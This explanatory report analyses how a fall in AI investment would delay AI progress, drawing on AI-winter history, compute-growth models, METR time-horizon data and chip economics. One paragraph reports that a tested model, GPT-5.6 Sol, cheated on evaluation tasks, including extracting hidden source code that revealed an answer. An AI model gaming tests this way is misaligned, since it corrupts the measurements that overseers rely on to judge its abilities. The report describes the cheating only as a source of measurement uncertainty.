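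According to Wikipedia, Japan gave up the Fifth Generation project's original goals in the 1990s. Drew McDermott of Yale had described much of this at a conference in 1984, as a worst case in which the vehicles would fail to drive, the Japanese project would lead nowhere, the startups would go out of business, and everybody would hurriedly rename their research.

The damage spread from companies to universities. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* finds this pattern in AI busts generally. Grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students. Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999 and didn't fully recover until the early 2010s. But Haigh has seen no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers. In South Korea, AI funding and publications kept rising.

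### What researchers achieved with less money

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* on backpropagation, the method that developers still use to train neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a picture of a digit, into an output by way of many adjustable numbers called weights. Backpropagation compares the output with the right answer, then works backward through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error. It changes every weight slightly:

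new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error ÷ change in weight)

The training program repeats this for every example, usually many times, so the method needs a lot of arithmetic. For a network with a million weights and a million training examples, one pass through the examples takes about six trillion operations. According to Roland and Shiman, computers at the end of the 1970s could perform around 20 million operations per second. At that speed, one pass would take three and a half days, and a hundred passes would take nearly a year.

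Researchers therefore had methods that worked on small problems long before they had the compute for large ones:

| Method | Introduced | What it could do early on | What it did on faster, cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical speech recognition | 1970s | Decode a sentence in about an hour on an IBM mainframe | Take dictation on home computers (1997) |
| Backpropagation | 1986 | Read handwritten digits on bank checks (1996) | Recognize objects in photographs (2012) |
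| Convolutional networks, which look for the same feature in every part of an image | 1989 | Read handwritten digits on bank checks (1996) | Recognize objects in photographs (2012) |
| LSTM, a network with a memory for earlier parts of a sequence | 1997 | Solve small test problems | Recognize speech on phones (mid-2010s) |

The 2012 result came 26 years after the *Nature* paper, from AlexNet, a program by Hinton and two students that easily won an image recognition contest. In *Between the Booms* (2024), Haigh credits its success to a combination of the group's techniques, which ran on graphics chips that provided cheap computing power.

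These methods lacked data as well as compute, and data was hard to find before the web. IBM's speech researchers got much of theirs from 100 million words of legal documents that the company had typed up to defend itself in antitrust cases. Neural networks were also deeply unfashionable. A leading 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences, during a boom in AI funding. If the boom had continued, much of the extra money would probably have gone to expert systems. Haigh thinks the loss of faith in the old methods made room for new ones.

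The cuts may still have done harm. Some students who might have improved neural networks in the 1990s presumably went into databases or finance instead, and we can't know what they would have discovered. But the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI research depends on investors' enthusiasm. Much of the most important work came from small groups in places such as Toronto and Montreal, and from companies such as IBM and Bell Labs that had income from other businesses.

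### Who paid for the chips?

AI researchers could wait for better computers because other people were paying to develop them. The American government owned more than half of the country's computers in the 1950s but only about 5 percent by 1975, according to Roland and Shiman. Heilmeier's cuts to AI research hardly affected chip makers, since most of their customers wanted computers for business. Later, office workers and families paid for faster personal computers, and video-game players paid for graphics chips. DARPA funded some unusual parallel computers, hoping to advance AI, but AlexNet's creators trained it on two graphics cards made for gamers.

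A simple formula shows how much this helped. If computing gets cheaper at a steady rate, a lab whose budget has fallen can work out how long it must wait to afford as much compute as before:

waiting time = years for computing per dollar to double × log₂(old budget ÷ new budget)

If computing per dollar doubles every two years, a lab that loses a third of its budget has to wait only about 14 months before it can buy as much computing as before. The same rate also limits how much a boom could have achieved. A tenfold increase in budget would have let a lab buy the computing power of 2012 in about 2005, less than seven years early.

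Today AI companies are a main source of demand for the most advanced chips. Nvidia became the world's most valuable company in June 2024 (Haigh, *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, 2025). Most of the cost of a new AI data center is computing equipment, so if the largest cloud companies stopped ordering, chip makers would lose many of the customers who pay for the next generation of designs and factories.

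Suppose that as a result computing per dollar took four years to double instead of two. The lab that lost a third of its budget would then have to wait 28 months instead of 14 to buy as much computing as before. Sales of chips for phones, games and ordinary business computing would still fund some progress, and a glut of unsold AI chips could make computing cheaper for a while. But AI developers who were short of money could no longer count on others to pay for better hardware, as researchers could in 1975 and 1990.

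Haigh suggests several reasons why early AI was so vulnerable to its funders' changing priorities: a handful of labs did most of the work, they needed expensive computers, and they had nothing to sell. The first two conditions hold again today, but AI companies now have plenty of paying customers. In 1975, a change of director at one agency could cut off much of the field's money. Nobody has that power today, though a fall in the stock market could affect nearly all the leading developers at once.

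### When the disappointment came first

In both winters, poor results helped cause the cuts. Lighthill could point to programs that had failed to scale up from toy problems, and Schwartz to expert systems that nobody could extend. Politics also mattered, since the Vietnam War, the quarrel in Edinburgh and the Reagan-era budget cuts would have hurt some good projects regardless of their results. But much of the money that funders withdrew had supported methods that were no longer making progress.

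AI research seemed to slow down after funders cut its budget in the AI winters, but it would have slowed somewhat anyway, so comparing progress before and after the cuts exaggerates the effect of funding. The winters don't show that cuts do little harm, either. Cancelling research on a method that has stopped working does little to slow progress, but a bust in the late 2020s might interrupt methods that are improving quickly, because the field in which METR found Anthropic speeding up is very different from the one Lighthill reviewed.

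The closest precedent for a cut in the middle of progress is DARPA's speech program, which lost its funding just after one of its systems, HARPY, had arguably met the program's target. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on speech at Carnegie Mellon, moved to IBM in 1975 because it was one of the few places still attempting large-vocabulary recognition. They later founded Dragon Systems, which survived on custom projects and government contracts until personal computers became fast enough, in 1997, for its program to take dictation. A longer DARPA program might have produced better dictation software, but it couldn't have made fast personal computers widely available.

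## How much would a fall in spending slow AI progress?

If companies halved their spending on AI chips and kept it there, AI that can do a month-long programming task would arrive roughly one to two years later. That estimate combines a published model of AI progress with recent figures on chip sales. It assumes that progress still depends on computing power as closely as it did between 2019 and 2025. People who model the question disagree mainly about that assumption, because AI systems now do part of the research.

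### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

Estimating how far a bust would delay AI requires a measure of progress, and the usual one is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent can be expected to complete at a given success rate. METR times experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, fits a curve relating success rate to task length, and finds the length at which the predicted success rate is 50 percent.

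OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50 percent time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks about that long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A time horizon of one month would not mean that AI could do anyone's job for a month, because the tasks used to measure it are self-contained, a computer can check the answers, and the human experts know no more about the project than a new employee would. AI agents do worse on messier work. But the measure grew at a steady exponential rate for six years, so researchers can compare its growth with the growth of compute.

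### From compute to capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two trends. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's research compute also grew exponentially. Two equations connect the trends. In the first, the time horizon depends on effective compute:

time horizon = F(efficiency of methods × training compute)

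Here F can be any smooth function. The second equation, which they borrow from the economics of research, describes how methods improve:

improvement in efficiency per year ∝ efficiency^(1 − β) × (experimental compute)^λ

The number λ describes how much faster researchers make discoveries when they have more compute for experiments, and β describes how much harder discoveries become as methods improve. Dividing both sides by efficiency gives its growth rate:

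growth rate of efficiency ∝ (experimental compute)^λ ÷ efficiency^β

If experimental compute stayed fixed while methods improved, the bottom of this fraction would rise and growth would fade. Growth can remain steady only if the top and bottom rise equally fast, which requires that

growth rate of efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental compute

These growth rates are logarithmic, so a quantity that quadruples every year is growing twice as fast as one that doubles.

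Suppose that a 1 percent rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ percent. If developers also keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, the two equations combine into one:

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of research compute

So if research compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast, doubling every 14 months instead of every seven. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. With those values, ten times as much training compute would make the time horizon about 2.8 times as long if methods stayed the same. If experimental compute also grew tenfold, and methods had time to improve as a result, the time horizon would be about 7.7 times as long.

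In their calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, rather than the supply of people or AI systems to do the research, limits how fast methods improve. This rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI improves AI faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. They acknowledge this and call the assumption contestable.

### A test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, a plot of the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should show a straight line for models built with the same methods, and parallel lines for families of models built with different methods. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise estimated time horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

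A single slope fitted to all 30 data points explained 90.6 percent of the variation that remained after each combination of model family and benchmark was given its own starting level (shared-slope R² = 0.906).

The lines did flatten somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same amount of data. The smaller models therefore had far more training data for their size than the largest did, so compute efficiency varied with size. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same prediction error, which raised the R² to 0.949.

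That is decent evidence for a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though it comes from only two families of models, both far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. It also tests only the first equation. The points would fall on the same line if researchers found better methods by thinking and hardly needed experiments, and in that case a bust would slow progress much less.

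If the remaining flattening is real, a slowdown would cause longer delays. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ decline as compute grew, the delay before AI could do week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

### Why distant milestones slip further

Suppose AI can do tasks that take a person eight hours. Before it can do tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours, the length of task it can do must double about 4.4 times (log₂(167 ÷ 8)). At seven months per doubling, that takes 31 months. If research compute grows half as fast, it takes 61 months, so AI can do month-long tasks two and a half years later.

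Every further doubling adds another seven months of delay. Whitfill and colleagues found the same pattern using OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, in which spending follows the past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. In their projection, AI that succeeds at half of month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that succeeds at 80 percent of them arrives seven years later than it would if the past trend continued. The second delay is longer because higher reliability takes longer to reach, so more of the progress happens after the slowdown begins.

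In these forecasts, OpenAI spends more every year, and the delay arises only because its spending grows more slowly than before. A bust, in which spending fell, would cause a longer delay.

### What has changed since 2025?

AI has progressed faster than the seven-month trend. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days over the whole period, but every 131 days since 2023. METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

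If time horizons had kept doubling every seven months after GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, they would have reached 40 hours in about January 2028. They reached that length at least 14 months earlier.

Developers' compute budgets have grown quickly, but not quickly enough to explain this. With the values above, research compute must grow about 3.8-fold a year for time horizons to double every seven months, and about 14-fold a year for them to double every 3.6 months. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Even if chips also gave 40 percent more computing per dollar every year, Anthropic's compute would have grown less than sixfold a year.

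Something other than compute growth has therefore probably contributed to the speed-up. One candidate is the use of AI in AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic found progress running at about twice its earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Another candidate is reinforcement learning. Developers may have made easy gains by moving compute into it, which they can do only once. If reinforcement learning explains most of the speed-up, progress may slow soon even without a bust.

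The measurements have become much less certain. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The gap between 11 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the recent rate. Nobody could detect a six-month delay from a bust in data this noisy.

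### From dollars to chips

Investors measure a bust in dollars, while the time-horizon model needs compute. Two facts make the conversion less direct than it looks.

Chips keep improving, so a flat budget buys more compute every year. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more and partly because hardware improved. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, the same budget buys 41 percent more each year.

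Companies also add new chips to the ones they already have. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in total capacity will also slow to about 2.5-fold a year, even without a bust.

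If AI compute is currently growing 2.5-fold a year and the world now has 100 units, it had 40 a year ago, so companies bought 60 during the year. If they halve their spending over the next year, that money would have bought 30 units at last year's prices, but it buys 42 because chips have improved. Total compute still grows by 42 percent, from 100 units to 142.

The same arithmetic gives the time AI would need to get from week-long to month-long tasks under different levels of spending:

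| Spending on AI chips | Growth of total compute in the first year | Months needed if time horizons had been doubling every 3.6 months | Months needed if they had been doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing at the current rate | 2.5-fold | 7 | 14 |
| Stops growing | 1.8-fold | 11 | 24 |
| Halves, then stays level | 1.4-fold | 19 | 38 |
| Falls 80 percent, then stays level | 1.2-fold | 36 | 61 |

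Halving spending would delay AI's ability to do month-long tasks by about one year on the recent trend and about two years on the older one. Even an 80 percent fall, which would be worse than the railway or telecom busts after one year, would delay it by about two and a half to four years.

These figures rest on some generous assumptions: that research compute is a fixed share of the world's total, that chips don't wear out, that every order takes effect at once, and that chips keep improving at the old rate. The last is doubtful if chip makers have just lost their best customers. On the other hand, a leading developer might do better than the world as a whole if a bust made chips cheap to rent.

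Once spending is level, the growth rate of total compute approaches the rate at which chips improve, about 41 percent a year in this example, whether spending has simply stopped growing, halved or fallen by 80 percent. A deeper fall leaves the world with less compute at every date, but the decades-long slowdown in progress comes from the end of growth in spending.

### How much do developers need investors?

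The two largest independent developers could perhaps pay for their current compute out of revenue. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to You, or close to $40 billion a year. Its annualized revenue had already passed $47 billion in May. OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, Epoch AI reports, and its annualized revenue was also about $50 billion.

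Both companies have other costs, such as salaries, and OpenAI has promised to buy far more compute in later years. But the comparison suggests that investors mostly pay for growth. If they stopped supplying money, Anthropic might have to stop expanding, but it wouldn't have to switch off most of its chips unless its revenue collapsed too.

### If compute stopped growing

In the time-horizon formula, zero growth in compute gives zero growth in capability. This is too pessimistic for the first few years, because the formula applies only after progress has settled at a new rate. The equation for methods covers the transition. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency has been improving about 3.5-fold a year (with a range from about 2-fold to 37-fold). If experimental compute stops growing and β is 1, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount every year. A developer then needs two years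 for the next 3.5-fold improvement, which used to take one year, and almost seven more for the one after that.

The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo's forecasting group uses, represents AI research in more detail, including the work AI systems do. In one run with settings Kokotajlo chose, AI could do all of an AI developer's coding in 2030, and superintelligence followed 16 months later. Stopping the growth of training and experimental compute at the start of 2027 delayed this coding milestone to 2039. Stopping it at the start of 2029 delayed the milestone by only about a year, to March 2031.

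The date matters so much because developers keep the compute they already have during a freeze. The effect builds slowly as they go without the chips they would have bought, so a freeze hardly delays a milestone only a year or so away. Anyone who shares Kokotajlo's more recent forecast of automated AI research in 2027 should expect even an immediate freeze to delay that milestone by much less than nine years.

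But a freeze that comes too late to delay the automated coder much could still slow later progress. The step from automated coder to superintelligence took about four years with the 2029 freeze and more than five with the 2027 freeze, instead of 16 months.

### If developers lost most of their chips

A developer could also lose compute it already uses, for instance because it can no longer pay the rent on its chips. In simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Model, progress slowed about sixfold (80 percent interval 3.5 to 8) when a developer's research compute fell tenfold, with equal cuts to training, experiments and the AI agents that help with research.

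Cutting compute doesn't undo past training, since the developer still has its best model. What falls is the rate at which it can add to that model's effective compute:

effective compute added per year = training compute × efficiency of methods

Just after the cut, this rate is a tenth of what it was. It then partly recovers, because researchers keep finding better methods and each remaining chip achieves more. Eventually capability and efficiency grow at the same rate, which happens when

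training compute × efficiency ÷ capability = research effort ÷ efficiency^b

where capability means the effective compute accumulated so far, and b describes how quickly better methods get harder to find. Research effort depends on experimental compute raised to a power z.

Now compare two developers whose models are equally capable, one of which has had its compute cut by a factor of k. Its research effort is lower by a factor of k^z. It has also had to find better methods to reach the same capability with fewer chips. By the equation above, its efficiency must be higher by a factor of k^((1 − z) ÷ (1 + b)), and since the easy improvements are used up, the next one is harder to find. Multiplying the two effects gives

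slowdown = k^((z + b) ÷ (1 + b))

If methods never get harder to improve, b is zero and the slowdown equals the loss of research effort, k^z. If they get harder very quickly, b is large and the slowdown approaches k, the full tenfold.

Interviews and surveys of AI researchers suggest that ten times as much experimental compute would give about 2.5 times as much research effort, which makes z about 0.4. A sixfold slowdown then corresponds to a b of about 1.7. The cut reduces research effort 2.5-fold, and the need for better methods slows the developer by another factor of 2.4, for a combined slowdown of about sixfold.

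A halving of research compute is more plausible than a tenfold cut. With k = 2 and the same exponent, progress would be about 1.7 times slower, with an 80 percent interval of roughly 1.5 to 1.9. A milestone that would have taken a developer two years to reach would take about three years and five months.

These slowdowns are relative to a developer whose compute and staff have stopped growing, which would already progress more slowly than one in a continuing boom. Relative to the boom of 2026, the slowdown from a tenfold cut should therefore be more than sixfold. The calculation also treats AI development as one long training run. Real developers sometimes have to start a new model from scratch, which would set back a developer with few chips more than one with many.

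The timing of the cut affects the result only modestly. If the cut came two years before AI could do all of a developer's coding, the median slowdown would be about fivefold.

### Bigger projects take longer

Compute growth may slow down even if investors never lose their nerve. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time, the gap between planning a new model and releasing it:

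| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Get a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Get a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

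The argument depends on how investors behave. They don't know whether a thousandfold expansion would be profitable, so they are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion first, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide about the next one. As lead times grow, they wait longer between decisions. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have reached a trillion dollars' worth in about 2030, but Epoch AI, allowing for lead times, expected this in about 2035.

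Epoch AI was less sure of the size of this effect than of its direction, and thought it could be half as large. The developer xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, though such projects usually take one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and investors may learn to judge a model's value before it goes on sale.

The slowdown had not shown up in developers' budgets by late 2026. OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025 and had committed to nearly four times that for 2026. But it is too early to call the forecast wrong, because Epoch AI had expected training compute to keep growing quickly for another year or two as developers gave training a larger share of their compute.

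If Epoch AI is right, a bust would delay AI by less than a comparison with the old trend suggests, since growth would have slowed anyway. But lead times would also make recovery slow. Suppose chip makers cancel a new factory in 2027 and investors regain their confidence in 2029. A factory started then would open in 2033 or 2034, though the bust lasted only two years. The cancellation might not affect developers at first, because they would have idle data centers and unsold chips to use.

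### Why the models disagree

Part of the disagreement disappears once one looks at what each calculation compares:

| Source | What happens to compute | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | Growth rate halves | Past growth continues | Progress is half as fast |
| AI Futures Model | Growth stops in 2027 | Growth continues | Automated coder in 2039, not 2030 |
| AI Futures Model | Growth stops in 2029 | Growth continues | Automated coder about a year late |
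| AI Futures Model, modified | A 90 percent cut, then no growth | No growth, but no cut | Progress is about 6 times slower |
| Formula for a cut | A 50 percent cut, then no growth | No growth, but no cut | Progress is about 1.7 times slower |
| Epoch AI | Larger projects take longer | The 2025 trend continues | A trillion dollars' worth of compute in 2035, not 2030 |

The rest of the disagreement is about how far research labor can replace experiments. Whitfill and colleagues leave labor out of their main model, in which halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizons by 50 percent. In an alternative version that includes human researchers, the cut is about 45 percent. The difference is small because they assume that OpenAI's staff grows only 1.6-fold a year.

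AI systems could make research labor grow much faster. If research labor grew tenfold a year and compute grew fourfold, then in the same equation, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of time horizons by less than 30 percent. The actual cut could be larger, because AI systems doing research also need chips to run on, and a thousand of them may have to wait for the same experiment. In the AI Futures Model, no amount of extra coding labor can raise research effort more than 15-fold.

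The evidence from Anthropic helps narrow this down. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, argues in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that extra labor has already made research about twice as fast, while compute has grown no faster than before. This rules out the strictest view, that extra labor makes little difference unless compute also grows faster. Whitfill and colleagues' main model is close to that view, so it probably overstates how much a bust starting now would slow AI research.

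Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later, and thinks this has always been the strongest version of the objection. Some new methods may also work only in very large training runs, in which case a developer with no new chips would never discover them. METR found no bottleneck ahead, which is some evidence against both worries. But its study covered a company whose compute budget had been growing fourfold a year, so it couldn't show how well AI researchers would do without that growth.

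A bust could provide the missing evidence. If developers' compute stopped growing and time horizons still doubled every few months for two or three years, the compute-only model would be wrong. If progress slowed sharply instead, the long delays that Whitfill and colleagues project would look much more credible, unless developers had also lost staff or cut their research for other reasons.

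## What could be built with the chips and methods that already exist?

If companies stopped buying AI chips, the ones they already own would keep running, and researchers would keep finding better ways to use them. Two years like that could bring as much progress as one year of the boom, or less than five months' worth if researchers need a growing supply of chips to test their ideas.

### The chips and their owners

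Researchers measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports that more than 60 very large AI data centers were running or under construction in July 2026. Together they had about 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, which implies that the total had grown to about 44 million.

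At any moment, some chips have left the factory but are not yet running in a data center. About 16 million H100-equivalents were working at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. If all sales had stopped then, working compute would still have grown by between a quarter and two-thirds over the next few months as the remaining chips were installed. Working compute would also keep growing at the start of a bust, provided the chips had buildings and electricity. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

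Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own few chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) reports that they still rented most of their compute in 2026.

The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025:

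| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | The electrical capacity of its data centers, which it disclosed |
| Anthropic | 1 or more | An OpenAI memo, and one large Amazon site |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 | Its data centers in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under 2 | A guess that it used just under half of Google's working chips |
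| Meta Superintelligence Labs | About 1 | A guess that it used half of Meta's chips |

The rest probably ran smaller companies' language models, image generators, biology and robotics software, and the recommender systems that choose posts and ads for Google and Meta users.

A leading developer could therefore expand for a while even if nobody made another chip. OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's working compute, so it could have doubled its supply by renting another 10 to 15 percent from other users. The five developers couldn't all do this for long. By these estimates, they already used about 40 percent of the total, so taking over every other AI chip in the world would have expanded their compute only 2.5-fold. Google and Meta would also be slow to give up the chips they use to sell advertising.

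This room to grow is shrinking. Epoch AI calculates that if the two leading developers have 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their supply every year while the world's total triples, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. So a bust in 2030 would leave them far less spare compute to rent than a bust in 2027.

### Promises to buy more

Contracts for future compute are less dependable than chips already in data centers. OpenAI has promised suppliers about $750 billion, which they will get only if OpenAI has the money when the bills come due.

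Totals of contracted spending can also count the same chips more than once. Suppose OpenAI agrees to rent $50 billion of compute from Oracle, and Oracle orders $30 billion of chips from Nvidia to provide it. The two contracts add up to $80 billion but cover a single set of chips. If OpenAI then can't pay, Oracle will try to cancel whatever Nvidia hasn't delivered, and both contracts will shrink. A half-finished data center with a power connection is better evidence of how much compute would survive a bust than a large contract is.

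### What happens to a bankrupt company's chips?

Chips can move from one AI developer to another without anyone going bankrupt. In the spring of 2026, xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025.

Bankruptcies would move chips in a similar way, but more cheaply. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mentions lenders holding data centers or their chips as collateral. These lenders may sell the chips, or let the company keep running them while a court decides who gets what. Either way, most of the chips will probably stay switched on, because an owner who can't get the old rent is better off accepting any rent that covers electricity, cooling and repairs than leaving them idle.

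Whether researchers gain from this depends on how their budgets fall compared with rents:

compute after the bust ÷ compute before = (1 − cut in budget) ÷ (1 − fall in rents)

A lab that loses half its budget while rents fall by 60 percent can rent 25 percent more compute than before. If rents fall by only 30 percent, it can rent 29 percent less.

Chip rents would fall that far only if demand for AI fell. In the first months of 2026, rents rose by about 30 percent. Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than the supply of chips to process them. If lenders stopped funding the neoclouds while demand was still this strong, rents would rise, and a lab with a smaller budget would also pay more for each chip.

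Most chips would not go through a bankruptcy. The five largest owners are unlikely to fail, and about a tenth of the world's AI compute is in China. That leaves roughly a fifth for neoclouds, xAI and other owners, only some of which would fail. The most likely buyers of their chips are companies that still have cash, such as the hyperscalers or a developer that sold shares before the crash. Cheap chips might therefore help the surviving leaders more than a university or a new company.

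### How long does a chip last?

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact figure is controversial. Many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use.

Estimates of a chip's useful life are controversial partly because reported profits depend on them. A company that pays $30,000 for a chip and spreads the cost over six years records a cost of $5,000 a year. If the chip turns out to be worth running for only three years, the true cost was $10,000 a year and the company overstated its profits. People who think chips age quickly will therefore believe AI companies earn less than they report. Chip owners can reply that customers still pay to use three-year-old chips.

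A chip usually stops being worth running before it breaks. During a boom, a company short of electricity may unplug a working chip because a newer one would do more with the same power. In a bust, fewer new chips would be available to replace it, so owners would have reason to keep old ones running longer.

Most of the world's AI chips are also young. Total compute roughly tripled in 2025. If it triples every year, two-thirds of it is always less than a year old, and only a ninth is more than two years old. Under that assumption, this is how much would still be working after all purchases stopped:

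| Years without purchases | If every chip lasts 3 years | If every chip lasts 5 years | If 15 percent retire each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 99% | 85% |
| 2 | 67% | 96% | 72% |
| 3 | 0% | 89% | 61% |
| 4 | 0% | 67% | 52% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 44% |

Chips fail at different ages, so the supply would not disappear all at once. But if chips last about five years, a two-year halt in purchases would remove very little installed compute, while a five-year halt could remove most of it.

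### How fast are methods improving?

Algorithmic progress is hard to measure precisely. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 3.5-fold a year, with a range from 2-fold to 37-fold.

The cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Better methods are only one reason. Chips also get cheaper, competitors accept smaller profits, and developers use large models to train small ones that do the same job. These prices also only measure the cost of doing what AI could already do. A company might make last year's model 100 times cheaper to run without learning how to build a much better one.

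Some of what looks like better software comes from new hardware. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first figure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which matter when a model works through a long task. Most of that extra growth would stop if companies stopped buying new chips.

Assuming that efficiency triples each year during the boom is therefore fairly cautious. It may be too cautious for Anthropic, given the speed-up METR found there.

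### Two years without new chips

Suppose that nobody buys new chips, that 15 percent of the existing ones retire each year, and that efficiency still triples every year. After two years,

effective compute = 0.85² × 3² ≈ 6.5 times the starting level.

If the stock of chips had instead grown 2.2-fold a year, a little slower than it has recently, the result would have been 6.6 times the starting level after one year and about 44 times (2.2² × 3²) after two. On these assumptions, a halt that began in January 2027 would leave developers in January 2029 about where they would have been in January 2028 had the boom continued.

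The figure of 6.5 is too high if researchers find better methods mainly by running experiments, because they would be running them on fewer and fewer chips. The equation that Whitfill and colleagues use for the growth of efficiency allows a rough correction. Suppose, in that equation, that each unit of compute spent on experiments adds the same absolute amount to efficiency, however good the methods already are. If efficiency was tripling every year when purchases stopped, it was then rising at a rate of about 1.1 a year from a level of 1. So

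efficiency after two years = 1 + 1.1 × (experiments run, in years' worth at the original rate).

With 15 percent of chips retiring each year, developers can run about 1.7 years' worth of experiments in two years. Efficiency then rises to only 2.9 times its starting level, where steady tripling would have brought it to 9:

| What happens to experiments | Efficiency after two years | Effective compute after two years | Time the boom would need to get there |
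|---|---|---|---|
| Methods improve as fast as before, regardless of experiments | 9 | 6.5 | 12 months |
| Experiments shrink as chips retire | 2.9 | 2.1 | 5 months |
| Developers also halve their experiments at the start | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2 months |

The last row describes a realistic response to a shortage of money. A company under pressure from its lenders would probably move chips from research to serving customers, because customers pay for models that already work and failed experiments bring in no revenue.

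These corrections may go too far, because researchers might be able to make up for lost experiments by thinking harder or choosing better ones. A leading developer could also rent chips that failed companies no longer use, and might then not have to cut its own experiments at all. But if experiments matter even half as much as in the second row, a long halt in chip purchases would slow AI progress a great deal.

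### Could AI do the research instead?

AI agents could ease the shortage by getting more out of each experiment. They could stop failing training runs early, write code that does the same work on fewer chips, and review the results of many old experiments before anyone runs a new one.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on how a developer uses such agents. By October, the company's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that researchers changed which tasks they delegated over these months, so better choices of task may explain part of the improvement.

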